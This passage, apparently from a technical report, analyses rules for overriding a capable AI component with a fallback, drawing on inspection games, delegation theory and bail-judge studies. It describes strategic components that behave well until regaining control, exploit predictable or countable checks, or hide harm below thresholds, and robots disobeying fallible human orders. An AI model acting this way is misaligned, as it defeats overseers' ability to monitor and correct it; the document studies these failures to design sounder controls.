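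The 5% limit applies to one test, so the chance of a wrong result grows with each new test, as it does with repeated proposals. Operators can keep the total below 5% by requiring a ratio of 40 in the first test, 80 in the second, 160 in the third and so on.

Retraining also affects the count of clean runs, because runs by an old version are weak evidence about a new one. Neural Simplex updates its network at every step while the fallback acts, so no single version builds up a record. A designer who wants both retraining and a readmission test should finish the retraining before the test begins.

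### What shadow mode can show

The test for handing control back requires runs of the capable component, but that component does not act while the trusted system is in control. It can run in shadow mode, where it proposes actions that are not carried out. People or programs can inspect these proposals, but they cannot observe what the actions would have caused.

For some machines, the method of Nakamura and colleagues can calculate how well each idle controller would have performed. After each step, it works out the effect of the latest disturbance, such as a gust of wind, and replays it for every idle controller, which requires an accurate model of the machine. With T steps and N controllers, regret is on the order of √(T log N), compared with T^⅔ N^⅓ for methods that use only the acting controller's performance. For two controllers and 10,000 steps, these come to about 83 and 585, ignoring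 constants and other logarithmic factors.

Without a model, the organisation can compare the proposals with the fallback's actions, as LazyDAgger does. This works if the fallback is a skilled person, but a less capable fallback would again cause many false alarms.

Reviewers can also judge the proposals directly, but they will miss some harmful ones. If they recognise only half the failures, true rates of 0.1% and 1% look like 0.05% and 0.5%, and the test needs 664 clean runs instead of 332. The test also covers only the kinds of harm reviewers can recognise.

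Shadow mode may also be too easy a test. A driving program might propose a slightly excessive speed before every bend. If the fallback is driving, the car enters each bend slowly, so the program is never tested on the results of its own earlier choices. Before returning full control, the organisation should therefore give the component a small share of real, reversible tasks, with the fallback ready to take over.

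### Quick to leave, slow to return

The main argument for leaving the loose setting quickly and returning to it slowly is that a mistaken return can lose much more than a delay. Suppose a fault has raised the capable component's failure rate to 1%. In the next 1,000 tasks it would take about ten harmful actions, and the loose setting would miss two of them, at a loss of 600 tasks. The component's advantage on the harmless tasks would be worth less than 300 tasks. Waiting for 332 clean runs gives up only about 100 tasks.

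But fewer than 1% of the actions flagged by the loose setting are harmful. If the organisation waited for 332 clean runs after every override, it would lose about three-quarters of the capable component's advantage, mostly because of false alarms. A better policy is to return control quickly after an isolated warning, and slowly after a confirmed failure or an unusual cluster of warnings.

The case for a slow return also assumes that the fallback stays safe. In Phan and colleagues' artificial pancreas, the fallback switches off the insulin pump. This is the only possible response to an excessive dose, since no controller can remove insulin from the body. Blood glucose should stay between 4 and 11 mmol/L, but the override rule guards only against levels below 4. A person with type 1 diabetes can't go without insulin for long, so this fallback becomes more dangerous the longer the pump stays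 off. Similarly, an aeroplane in a holding pattern eventually runs out of fuel, and a car stopped in a motorway lane may be hit from behind.

In such cases the designer has to compare two changing risks. Suppose the fallback has a 0.01% chance of causing harm in its first hour, and the chance doubles every hour. If the capable component's risk is 0.5% an hour, the fallback is safer for six hours and more dangerous from the seventh, when its risk reaches 0.64%. Clean results in shadow mode would lower the estimate of the capable component's risk and justify handing control back sooner.

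The rule for handing control back needs a maximum time for the fallback as well as a minimum. If the capable component has not passed its test by the maximum, returning control to it automatically may be no safer than continuing with the fallback, so the designer should arrange another option in advance, such as a person who can take over or a different fallback that can act for longer.

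## When the capable component may act strategically

The readmission test treats failures as accidents that occur at a fixed rate, so it gives the wrong answer if the capable component behaves well only until it has control. Behaviour is *strategic* when it depends on what others will do, or in this case on what the switching rule will do. A contractor who overbills only when nobody audits the invoices is acting strategically. A program can also act strategically if its training rewarded something other than what its operators want. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) notes that such a program need not be malicious or conscious, since having different objectives is enough. The research field of AI control studies this problem for language models.

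### Chance failure and chosen failure

Past good conduct is weaker evidence when a component can choose when to fail. A component that fails rarely and by chance may still fail the readmission test, but one that behaves well on purpose until it regains control is certain to pass. A clean record is therefore slight evidence that a component is the second kind rather than the first. Good conduct still rules out a component that does harm whether or not anyone is checking, and it is much better evidence if the component can't tell a test from real work.

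Average error rates also stop predicting harm, and the relevant figure becomes the miss rate for the worst kind of harm the component could choose. Suppose harmful actions in the running example come in five equally common kinds, and the loose setting stops every action of four kinds and none of the fifth. It then stops 80% of accidents. If the component chooses its harmful actions and knows which kind gets through, the rule stops none. The organisation still gives up the capable component's advantage on 9,999 harmless tasks, so its annual gain is 266,970 tasks, about 3,000 less than with no override.

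The base rate is also no longer a fixed input. The component may take more harmful actions under a lax rule and none under a strict one, so the designer can't measure the base rate under one rule and use it to set the threshold for another. The average damage from a harmful action isn't fixed either, because a component that chooses when to fail can wait until the stakes are high or until it has built up a loss budget.

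Giving the component more information can lead to worse outcomes. Fudenberg and Liang contrast this with ordinary prediction error, where better data usually leads to better decisions. A hostile system could find the patients whom a treatment would hurt by using the same records that help a well-meaning system find those who need it.

The safe-set argument still holds if the capable component acts strategically, because it does not depend on why the component proposes an action. Strategic behavior is a problem for rules that rely on a fallible warning signal or on spot checks.

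### The inspection game

Arms control researchers faced this problem in the 1960s. Inspectors could make only a limited number of visits, and the inspected country could plan around them. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the resulting theory, which extends ordinary statistical testing to cases where the other side reacts to the test. Auditors and environmental regulators also use the theory.

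In the simplest version, an inspector decides whether to check an action, and an inspectee decides whether to comply or commit a violation. For a switching rule, the inspectee is the capable component and a violation is a harmful action. Complying is worth zero to the inspectee. A violation that nobody checks gains it g, and one that the inspector catches costs it c. If the inspector checks with probability p, a violation is worth on average

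(1 − p)g − pc

This is zero or less when

p ≥ g/(g + c)

Suppose an undetected violation gains the inspectee g = 1 and a detected one loses it c = 9. The inspector then has to check 10% of actions to remove the expected gain from a violation. On average, a violation still gains the inspectee 0.5 if the inspector checks 5% of actions, and loses it 1 if the inspector checks 20%. The inspector can therefore prevent every violation while leaving most actions unchecked, which no rule could do if the failures were accidents.

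The required inspection rate rises with the gain from misbehaving. If one action offers a gain of 100 and the penalty is still 9, the inspector has to check it about 92% of the time. A single rate for all actions will therefore be too low for the most dangerous ones or wastefully high for the rest.

Checks that make mistakes deter less. If a check recognises a share d of violations, the inspector needs a rate of at least g/(d(g + c)), which is 12.5% when d is 80%. If d is below 10%, even checking everything is not enough. False alarms weaken deterrence as well, because an inspectee that may pay the penalty anyway has less reason to comply. With f for the share of compliant actions that a check wrongly flags, and the same penalty for a false alarm, the condition becomes

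p ≥ g/(d(g + c) − fc)

With d at 80% and f at 10%, the rate rises to about 14%. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) traces how researchers added both kinds of error to the original games, starting with models of a single inspection. In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) studied repeated inspections with false alarms and concluded that, under reasonable assumptions, an inspectee that knows the procedure in advance will still comply.

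The possibility of strategic behaviour is also a better reason to randomise thresholds than meeting a cap on average. Actions below a fixed threshold are certain to pass, whereas random checks below the threshold put all of them at some risk of being checked.

### Committing to a rate in advance

If checking at the deterrent rate makes the inspectee always comply, the checks never find anything. Since each check uses resources, the inspector would then rather stop, and once the checks stop, the inspectee again benefits from violations.

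Suppose each check costs the inspector 1, an undetected violation costs 100, and a violation that the inspector catches costs 20 in addition to the check. If both sides decide separately and neither can bind itself, the only stable outcome, or *equilibrium*, is for both to randomise. The inspector checks 10% of actions, which leaves the inspectee indifferent between complying and violating. The inspectee commits violations at a rate q that leaves the inspector indifferent between checking and not checking:

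1 + 20q = 100q

This gives q = 1.25%, and the inspector's average cost per action is 1.25.

Now suppose the inspector announces the 10% rate first and cannot go back on it. The inspectee gains nothing from a violation and complies. The inspector's only loss comes from checking and averages 0.1 per action. Checking is as frequent as before, but the total loss falls by more than 90% because the violations have stopped. At exactly 10% the inspectee is still indifferent between complying and violating, so a cautious inspector would announce 11%.

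Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, proves this for a general class of games and credits the idea to Michael Maschler, who imagined the inspector spinning a roulette wheel that both sides could verify. Commitment also changes the effect of a heavier penalty. Without it, raising the penalty from 9 to 99 lowers the equilibrium rate of checking to 1%, but the inspectee still commits violations 1.25% of the time, because that rate depends only on the inspector's payoffs. With commitment, the inspector can check a tenth as often under the heavier penalty, and the inspectee still commits no violations.

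A switching rule in software is a good way to commit to a rate of random checks, since it can reliably make a random draw for every action. The weak point is the organisation that owns the rule. After a year of checks that found nothing, a manager may conclude that they are a waste of money, although a successful deterrent would produce the same result. An organisation that wants the benefit of commitment has to make the checking rate hard to lower.

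### Checks that the component can count

The inspector often has a fixed number of checks instead of a fixed rate. In a game by Melvin Dresher, an inspectee can commit one violation over several periods and sees each inspection as it happens. Suppose there are three periods and one inspection, and the inspectee gains 1 for an uncaught violation and loses 1 for a caught one. In von Stengel's solution, the inspector uses the inspection in the first period with 25% probability, in the second with 25%, and in the third with 50%. The last period gets more weight because the inspectee can safely commit a violation once the inspection has been used.

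Even under this best schedule, the inspectee gains 0.5 on average. If the inspector commits to the schedule in advance, the inspectee complies until the inspection has been used and then violates, which happens half the time. A daily quota of checks has the same defect if the capable component can count them. A separate random draw for each action avoids this, because one check then doesn't make later checks less likely.

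Von Stengel shows that in these games the best probability of inspection depends only on how many periods and inspections are left, provided that the penalty for each violation is proportional to its gain. The inspector therefore does not need to know how many violations have already succeeded. This is useful because an inspector normally learns nothing about what happened in periods without an inspection.

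### When a penalty has no effect

Deterrence depends on c, the inspectee's loss when caught. If c is zero, the required rate is g/(g + 0), or 100%. At any lower rate, a violation still gains the inspectee something on average, so it keeps trying.

Without an effective penalty, checks stop only the harmful actions they catch. If the capable component in the running example attempted 100 harmful actions a year and the organisation checked a random 10% of all actions, the checks would stop about ten of them and miss about 90. With an effective penalty, the same checks could prevent all 100 by deterring the component from attempting them. The designer therefore has to know whether a system relies on deterrence or interception.

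A contractor can be penalised by losing a fee or a licence, but it is not obvious what would count as a penalty for a program. The prospect of losing access or being retrained deters a program only if it affects what the program does. Even without deterrence, removing the component after the first violation that a check catches limits the damage. If the organisation checked 10% of actions and its checks were perfect, an average of nine harmful actions would succeed before the component was removed. At a loss of 300 tasks each, the organisation would lose 2,700 tasks, which it could absorb. If a single harmful action could be catastrophic, the organisation would have to check every action that could do such harm, or prevent the component from taking those actions.

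### Letting the better-informed party choose up to a cap

The conflict is often milder than in an inspection game. A department head knows how much money a project needs, wants it to succeed, and asks for somewhat more than it needs. The finance office knows less about the project but has no such bias. Economists call the question of how much freedom to give the better-informed party *optimal delegation*. Holmström posed it in its modern form, and Melumad and Shibano worked out important cases. In *Optimal delegation* (2008), Alonso and Matouschek study the case where the less informed party, the *principal*, cannot pay the better-informed *agent* for good behaviour. The principal commits to a set of permitted decisions, and the agent picks one.

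Let s be the amount the project needs, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Only the department head knows s. The finance office's loss is the squared difference between the amount spent and s. The department head always wants to spend s + b, where the bias b is 0.2.

If the finance office decides alone, its best choice is 0.5, and its average loss is 1/12, or 0.083. If the department head has full freedom, spending is always 0.2 too high, and the loss is 0.2² = 0.040. Now suppose the department head may spend any amount up to a cap z. When s is below z − b, the cap has no effect and the loss is b². When s is higher, spending equals z and the loss is (z − s)². Averaging over all values of s gives

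loss = b²(z − b) + (b³ + (1 − z)³)/3

As z rises, the loss changes at the rate b² − (1 − z)², which is zero when z = 1 − b. The best cap is therefore 0.8, with a loss of 0.024 + 0.0053, or about 0.029.

| Arrangement | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Finance office decides alone | 0.083 |
| Department head has full freedom | 0.040 |
| Cap of 0.7 | 0.032 |
| Cap of 0.8 | 0.029 |
| Cap of 0.9 | 0.031 |

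The cap is 0.8 because the department head wants to spend at least that much whenever the project needs between 0.6 and 1, and the average need in that range is 0.8. So 0.8 is the finance office's best guess of the project's need when all it knows is that the department head wants to spend that much or more.

This rule is a one-sided override that passes every request up to 0.8 and reduces anything higher to 0.8. Low requests need no check, because someone who always wants more has no reason to ask for too little. In the example, the rule overrides 40% of requests, and every override brings spending closer to what the project needs, except when s = 1, where the request and the cap are both wrong by 0.2.

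If the finance office tried to do better by subtracting 0.2 from every request, a department head who expected the deduction would ask for 0.2 more. The cap works because the finance office promises not to use what a permitted request reveals.

A veto can enforce the same limit. The department head proposes an amount, and the finance office either accepts it or imposes a default of 0.8. If the proposal is 0.7, the finance office can infer that the project needs 0.5, so accepting (0.2 too much) is better than imposing the default (0.3 too much). If the proposal is 0.9, the project needs 0.7, and the default is better. The finance office therefore has no reason to depart from the rule if its only choices are the proposal and the default. *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (2022) credits Mylovanov with the general result that a veto with a well-chosen default can do as well as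 the best permitted set. It also reports Dessein's finding that, when the default is taken as given, full freedom is better than a veto unless the conflict of interest is extreme. Dessein's case is closer to most switching rules, because their default is limited to what the fallback system can do.

A cap can make a badly biased component useful. With a bias of 0.3, giving the department head full freedom produces a loss of 0.090, which is worse than if the finance office decided alone. A cap of 0.7 lowers the loss to 0.054. The best cap falls to 0.5 only when the bias reaches 0.5, and the department head then always spends exactly what the finance office would have chosen alone.

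Forbidding a range in the middle does not help here. If the finance office ruled out amounts between 0.4 and 0.6, a department head who wanted something in that range would move to the nearer end. Spending would stay the same on average but vary more, and the loss would rise by about 0.0007. *Optimal Delegation under Unknown Bias* (Tanner, 2018) uses this argument to show that, when all states are equally likely, filling such gaps benefits any principal who dislikes risk.

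For other patterns of need, leaving a gap in the permitted amounts can work better than a cap. *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) gives an example with a bias of 0.1. In the terms used here, suppose the project needs either 0.4 or 0.9, with equal probability. If the finance office permits only those two amounts, the department head picks the right one each time. The best cap, 0.9, lets the department head spend 0.5 when 0.4 is enough, for an average loss of 0.005. Alonso and Matouschek find that permitting an unbroken range is best when the two parties' preferences are sufficiently aligned, so a cap suits mild conflicts better than severe ones.

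### When nobody knows the component's preferences

The most serious objection to these games is that they assume the designer knows what the other side wants. An inspector who believes that g is 1 checks 10% of actions, but if g is really 2, deterrence requires checking 18%, and the lower rate deters nothing. A finance office that sets a cap of 0.8 because it believes the bias is 0.2 has a loss of 0.088 if the bias is really 0.4, slightly worse than if it decided alone. Preferences are also hard to measure. Alonso, Gan and Hu (2025) note in *Robust Delegation* that measuring them requires repeated observations of the same decision, and a strategic component has reason to make those observations misleading.

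If the designer at least knows how likely each bias is, a single cap for everyone can work well. Tanner proves that, with equally likely states and squared loss, it is as good as any menu of options meant to make agents reveal their bias. The formula above gives a cap of 1 minus the square root of the average squared bias. If the bias is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3, the cap is 0.776, a little lower than for a known bias of 0.2. Overestimating the bias does little harm. If the department head turns out to have no bias, a cap of 0.8 adds a loss of only 0.003.

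Worst-case design, which minimises the highest loss that could occur in any state rather than the average loss, requires less knowledge. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a rule designed for the largest possible upward bias remains the best worst-case rule when the true bias is anywhere between zero and that limit, even if the bias varies with the state. The designer therefore needs to know only the direction of the bias and an upper bound on it.

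Randomising gives a better worst-case guarantee than any fixed rule. He and colleagues show that no fixed rule can guarantee a loss below b², where b is the agent's bias, or below 0.25 if b is more than a half. When the bias is 0.2, full freedom is therefore as good as any cap in the worst case. When the bias is 0.5, the principal can fix the action at 0.25 with probability one-third and otherwise let the agent choose anything from 0.5 to 1. The fixed action limits the damage when the state is low, and the freedom helps when it is high. The worst-case average loss is 0.1875, compared with 0.25 for the best fixed rule.

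The best random rule lowers the worst-case loss further, to about 0.166. It always offers the same low default, forbids a range just above it, and sometimes allows a range of higher actions with random limits. The forbidden range stops the agent from always choosing an action slightly above the default, so the agent leaves the default only when a much higher action is attractive. For small biases, the added complexity helps little. With a bias of 0.2, the formula from He and colleagues gives a worst-case loss of 0.0393 instead of 0.0400, so a designer could reasonably keep to a simpler rule.

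Jia proves that if the principal knows the average state but not how the states are distributed, and the agent's bias is small enough compared with that average, the best rule is to draw a cap at random, announce it, and let the agent choose freely below it. This guarantees more than any fixed cap because no single distribution of states is the worst for every cap. *Prior-Free Delegation* (2026) covers an agent that leans upwards in some states and downwards in others. In some of these cases, the best rule randomises even where the principal and agent agree, because doing so keeps the agent honest in other states.

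Quotas can work without an estimate of the agent's bias if the agent makes many decisions. *Aligned Delegation* (Frankel, 2014) shows that rankings, budgets and quotas can make agents with different preferences act as if they shared the principal's. Suppose a bank requires a loan officer to approve exactly 30 of 100 applications. A lenient officer would otherwise approve more than a strict one, but under the quota both would pick the 30 they consider safest.

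That works only if the officer ranks the applications as the bank would. Fudenberg and Liang study a system that may rank them in reverse. In their example, a treatment helps four patients in nine, each success counts as +1 and each failure as −1, and the designer requires the system to treat four-ninths of patients. A cooperative system treats exactly those who benefit and averages +0.44 per patient, while a hostile one treats only patients who don't benefit and averages −0.44. They prove that, when the system's information is unrestricted, every unit of possible gain comes with a unit of possible loss, whatever quota the designer sets.

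Limiting the system's information can increase the possible gain relative to the possible loss. Suppose the system's data cannot single out patients with less than a one-in-three chance of benefiting, and the system may treat one patient in six. The best result is then +0.17 and the worst −0.06, so the possible gain is about three times the possible loss. Fudenberg and Liang also find that a more cautious designer should first withdraw the system from groups where the best default is clearest. The system can add little when the default is already nearly right, but it can do a lot of harm. With success rates of 10%, 70% and 44% in three age groups, the designer would stop using the system for the 10% group first and for the 44% group last.

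Worst-case design therefore answers the objection well when the designer can justify bounds on g and c. An inspector who is sure only that g is at most 3 and c is at least 6 can deter violations by checking a third of all actions. But if c might be zero, the inspector must check every action, and the organisation's protection then depends entirely on how reliable the check is.

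## Checking whether overrides improve outcomes

Whether overrides help an organisation depends on how often the capable component is wrong and how often the judge (the person or program that decides whether to override it) is wrong.

### The value of a veto

Suppose an action is worth +1 with probability 0.7 and −1 with probability 0.3, and blocking it is worth zero. If the capable component acts freely, the average result is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A perfect judge would block only the bad actions and raise the average to 0.7. A judge who errs with probability e, on good and bad actions alike, achieves

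0.7(1 − e) − 0.3e = 0.7 − e

The veto therefore helps only if the judge's error rate, e, is below 0.3. If the capable component improves until 95% of its actions are good, letting it act freely yields 0.9 and the veto yields 0.95 − e, so the veto helps only if e is below 0.05. A judge with a 10% error rate would go from useful to harmful. An organisation that upgrades the capable component has to check whether its overrides still help.

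Much less accurate judges are useful when harm is far worse than a lost benefit. Overrides improve outcomes on average if the share that are correct exceeds the break-even chance of harm, which is 50% here but only about 0.1% in the running example.

The calculation is a simple case of the model in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). A robot's goal is to do what a person wants, but it has incomplete information about what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off. If the person always judges correctly, letting them decide never lowers the expected result, and raises it whenever the action could turn out either good or bad. A robot that already has full information about the action's value gains nothing by deferring to a fallible person. *The Off-Switch Game* gives the example of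 a self-driving car, which should not offer an off switch to an unaccompanied toddler it is taking to preschool.

Their model of human error is favourable to the veto. The person allows an action worth U with probability

1/(1 + e^(−U/β))

where e is now the mathematical constant and a larger β means more random choices. With β = 1, the person errs 27% of the time on actions worth +1 or −1, but only about once in 22,000 times on actions worth +10 or −10. Errors thus become rare exactly where they matter most. A weaker judge may have no such advantage, because a severe harm can be as hard to recognise as a mild one. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops this assumption and works out the robot's best choice for any pattern of human error.

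### Obeying a fallible judge

If the judge is sometimes wrong, the capable component could do better by ignoring mistaken overrides. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that takes orders from a person who sometimes chooses badly. The robot can estimate the person's preferences from all the orders so far and act on that estimate. They prove that the best such robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and better if the person sometimes errs.

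The proof assumes that the robot has the right model of what people care about. In simulations, a robot whose model left out relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. For example, a grocery-ordering program whose model omits allergies might treat a customer's refusal of nuts as a mistake. Adding irrelevant features did much less damage. It made the robot more obedient, but the robot still did better than a blindly obedient one.

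Milli and colleagues propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders. For each one, it infers preferences from that order alone and checks whether they would lead it to the action ordered. With their estimation method and the right features, the two actions should nearly always match. If they often differ, the robot keeps obeying. In simulations, the test improved results when features were missing and did no harm otherwise.

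They conclude that robots should err on the side of obedience while their models are unreliable. This is a reason for a switching rule to make overrides binding and record the capable component's objections for later review. The test works only if the capable component is cooperative, since a strategic one could agree during the trial and disobey afterwards.

### What happens when people override algorithms

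The best evidence on overrides comes from American courts, where judges decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, simulated replacing judges with an algorithm that predicts crime. The algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.8% while jailing the same number of people, or cut the jail population by 42.0% with no more crime. The simulation did not test whether judges who see an algorithm's advice can improve on it.

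*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines whether judges improve outcomes when they override an algorithm, using 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The algorithm recommended release or detention, and judges overrode it in 18% of cases. A lenient judge will see more misconduct (missed court dates or new arrests) than an equally skilled strict one, so the paper compares each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate.

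About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. On average, overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 69% of judges (standard error 14 points) did worse than releasing the same number of defendants at random. The results barely changed when the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, so the judges were not just accepting minor offences to prevent serious ones. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports that the economist Ashesh Rambachan found at least 32% of judges in New York City made bail decisions inconsistent with maximising expected utility.

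A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, points the other way. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) randomly chose the cases in which a judge saw a risk assessment. The judge's decision differed from the algorithm's recommendation in 30% of cases when he didn't see the assessment and about 25% when he did, but his error rate did not change. The algorithm alone would have made more errors than the judge, mainly by demanding cash bail from people who would have behaved well. This comparison did not hold the release rate constant, so some of the difference may reflect a stricter algorithm rather than worse predictions. The trial also covered only one judge.

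Evidence from other fields suggests that whether overrides help depends on the relative ability of the two parties. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the combined systems, so most resemble overrides. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Adding people lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations where AI alone was better than people alone, while adding AI raised it by 0.46 where people were better.

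One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at knowing when to trust the AI. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and AI systems have improved greatly since then, so human overrides probably now lower accuracy on more tasks. But most of these experiments measured accuracy or quality, and an override that lowers accuracy can still be worthwhile if it prevents much worse errors.

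### Conditions under which overrides helped

Overrides helped most when the person had relevant information that the algorithm lacked. In Angelova and colleagues' data, the best judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others and for similar defendants, so they did better because of how they used the information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the best judges gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to vivid events. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they detained more low-risk defendants, but misconduct rates did not detectably change.

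A child protection trial found a clear benefit from combining people and an algorithm. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, randomly varied whether teams of about five social workers could see a risk score when deciding which of 4,681 reported families to investigate. The score summarised a family's history, while the workers also knew what the caller had just reported. Hospital admissions for child injuries were 21% lower when teams could see the score, although they investigated no more families overall.

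Grimon and Mills estimate that the workers with the score also did better than the algorithm would have alone. They could not test this directly, because letting the algorithm decide was legally and practically impossible. They think the workers' extra information and the group discussion both contributed, but the trial did not vary either one.

People and AI can also correct each other's errors when they make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups combining doctors and AI systems did better than either alone. Those groups pooled their answers, whereas an override lets one side make the final decision.

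In Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis, explaining the AI's advice or stating its confidence made no significant difference. A designer who wants better overrides should therefore first give the judge facts that the capable component lacks, such as a current list of fraudulent accounts. The evidence as a whole is weak. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies, more than half of which had a serious risk of bias.

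### The outcome nobody sees

After an override, nobody learns what the rejected action would have done. Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) defines it as the lack of observed outcomes under one of the possible decisions. In bail cases, a defendant in jail can't miss a court date, so the records don't show whether the detention was necessary.

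The missing outcomes can make a good rule look unnecessary. In the running example, the loose setting passes 989,921 actions a year, of which 20 are harmful. Among those actions, the capable component does harm about once in 49,500, but its true rate is once in 10,000. A manager who relied on the lower rate might remove the rule, not realizing that the rate is low because of it.

Judges also lack feedback when outcomes are missing. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) found that people fell further behind algorithms at predicting reoffending when they did not immediately learn whether each prediction was right.

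The problem disappears if the organisation can score the rejected output without acting on it. A program can still classify a post that goes to a human moderator, for instance, and the organisation can compare both answers with the correct one. Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, show that

change in overall accuracy = share of cases handed over × average improvement on those cases

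If a system hands over 10% of cases and overall accuracy rises by two points, people did 20 points better on those cases than the program would have. In tests on chest X-rays, handing over the hardest fifth of cases improved accuracy by 26 points for male patients, but the improvement for female patients was smaller and not statistically significant. On galaxy photographs, people did worse than the program would have once the system handed over more than about 30% of cases.

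A payment or a drug dose has no answer key, so the organisation needs another way to estimate what would have happened.

### Randomising close decisions

The most reliable method is to randomise overrides when the warning signal is close to the threshold. The system can pass a random half of these actions and override the rest, and the organisation can compare the results. If the threshold is at the break-even point, this makes outcomes only slightly worse on average. But distinguishing a 0.1% chance of harm from a 0.2% chance takes roughly 10,000 passed actions, of which ten or twenty would be harmful, so the method is unsuitable where a single harmful action would be intolerable.

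Randomising works only if nobody interferes with the draw and the treatment of one action doesn't affect the results of others. The findings also apply only to actions near the threshold, because an action with a very high score may be far more dangerous.

If the organisation can't randomise, it can compare actions just above the threshold with those just below it, a method called *regression discontinuity*. Palomba and colleagues explain that this works if the average results of each component would change smoothly with the score. The assumption fails if another safeguard starts at the same score, or if a strategic component keeps its harmful actions just below the threshold. The method also needs many cases near the threshold. Most of the estimates Palomba and colleagues made on real data sets were not statistically significant, partly because the test sets were small.

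Where a person has to make every decision, researchers can randomise the advice instead, as Ben-Michael and colleagues did. Suppose two groups each contain 1,000 defendants. Without advice, the judge releases 700, of whom 600 behave well and 100 do not. With advice, the judge releases 720, of whom 630 behave well and 90 do not. Nobody knows N, the number in each group who would behave well if released, but random assignment makes it about equal in both. The errors are the released defendants who misbehave plus the detained ones who would have behaved:

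- without advice: 100 + (N − 600)
- with advice: 90 + (N − 630)

The advice prevents 40 errors, whatever N is. This holds only if the advice affects defendants solely through the judge's decision. The assumption would fail if, for example, a judge told a defendant about a risk score and this changed the defendant's behaviour. The design gives only upper and lower limits on how well the algorithm would do alone, because some of its decisions would differ from every decision the judge made.

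### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Angelova and colleagues used differences between judges in place of an experiment. Defendants arrested at the same time and place got a judge more or less at random, so each judge faced a similar mix of cases. If a judge released every defendant below a certain risk score, the researchers could measure that group's true misconduct rate. Few judges are that lenient, so for the 62 judges, the researchers plotted the misconduct rates of released defendants against the judges' release rates and extended the line to a release rate of 100%. Repeating this at different risk scores showed how the algorithm would have done at each judge's release rate.

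The method assumes that judges get comparable cases, that the line continues beyond the data, and that the researchers measure what judges are supposed to prevent. It does not require the judges to be equally skilled. Without comparing judges, the range of possible answers is too wide to be useful, since anywhere from 0% to 98% of them did worse than the algorithm, depending on whether none or all of the detained defendants would have misbehaved.

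An automatic rule doesn't vary in strictness the way judges do, but the organisation can create that variation by randomly assigning actions to different thresholds. In the running example, it could use the loose setting for half the actions and the strict setting for the other half. The loose half would pass about 45,000 actions that the strict setting would have overridden, and about seven or eight of them would be harmful. The organisation still wouldn't learn anything about actions that both settings override. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes the same limit for human experts, since a case that every expert rejects never produces an outcome.

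Statistical adjustment can fill in some missing outcomes if the records are complete. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) considers decision-makers who see information that the algorithm does not. Exact estimates then require assuming that decisions are unrelated to outcomes among cases with the same recorded facts, and that every kind of case has some chance of having its outcome observed. A fixed threshold breaks the second assumption because actions above it never go ahead, so their outcomes are never observed.

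### Expert review of a random sample

Experts can also examine a random sample of overrides and judge whether each rejected action would have done harm. This is the only one of these methods that covers actions far above the threshold without letting any of them through. It depends on the experts recognising the harm, and when harm is rare, even a small error rate can greatly distort the results.

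Under the loose setting, about 0.8% of overrides are right, so a sample of 500 contains about four correct ones. If the experts make no mistakes and find four, the true share is probably between 0.3% and 2%, well above the break-even level of 0.1%. But if they wrongly call 1% of harmless actions harmful, they will add about five false cases to the four real ones. Even if a rule never stopped anything harmful, they would report that about 1% of its overrides were right. A second expert should therefore check every case that the first calls harmful.

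Reviewers should not know what the rule decided. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied a natural experiment with bail judges and found that recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. An expert who knows that the system blocked an action may likewise be more inclined to call it harmful.

### What to log and review

The log should cover the actions that the rule passed as well as those it overrode. For each action, it should contain:

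- the proposed action, the fallback's action and the one that took effect
- the warning score, the threshold and the versions of both components
- everything the judge saw, and the reason for any override, chosen from a fixed list
- the probability used in any random draw, and its result
- the type of task, the eventual outcome and the date on which someone discovered it

The override rate is easy to measure but hard to interpret. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) cites studies in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Such rates could mean that most alerts were pointless or that tired staff had stopped reading them. The rate can also change without an improvement in outcomes. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election followed more recommendations to detain just before the vote,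 with little change in misconduct. A sudden change in the rate is still worth investigating.

Reviewers should compare the share of overrides that were right with the break-even chance of harm, not with 50% or 100%. By that standard, the loose setting's 0.8% is good.
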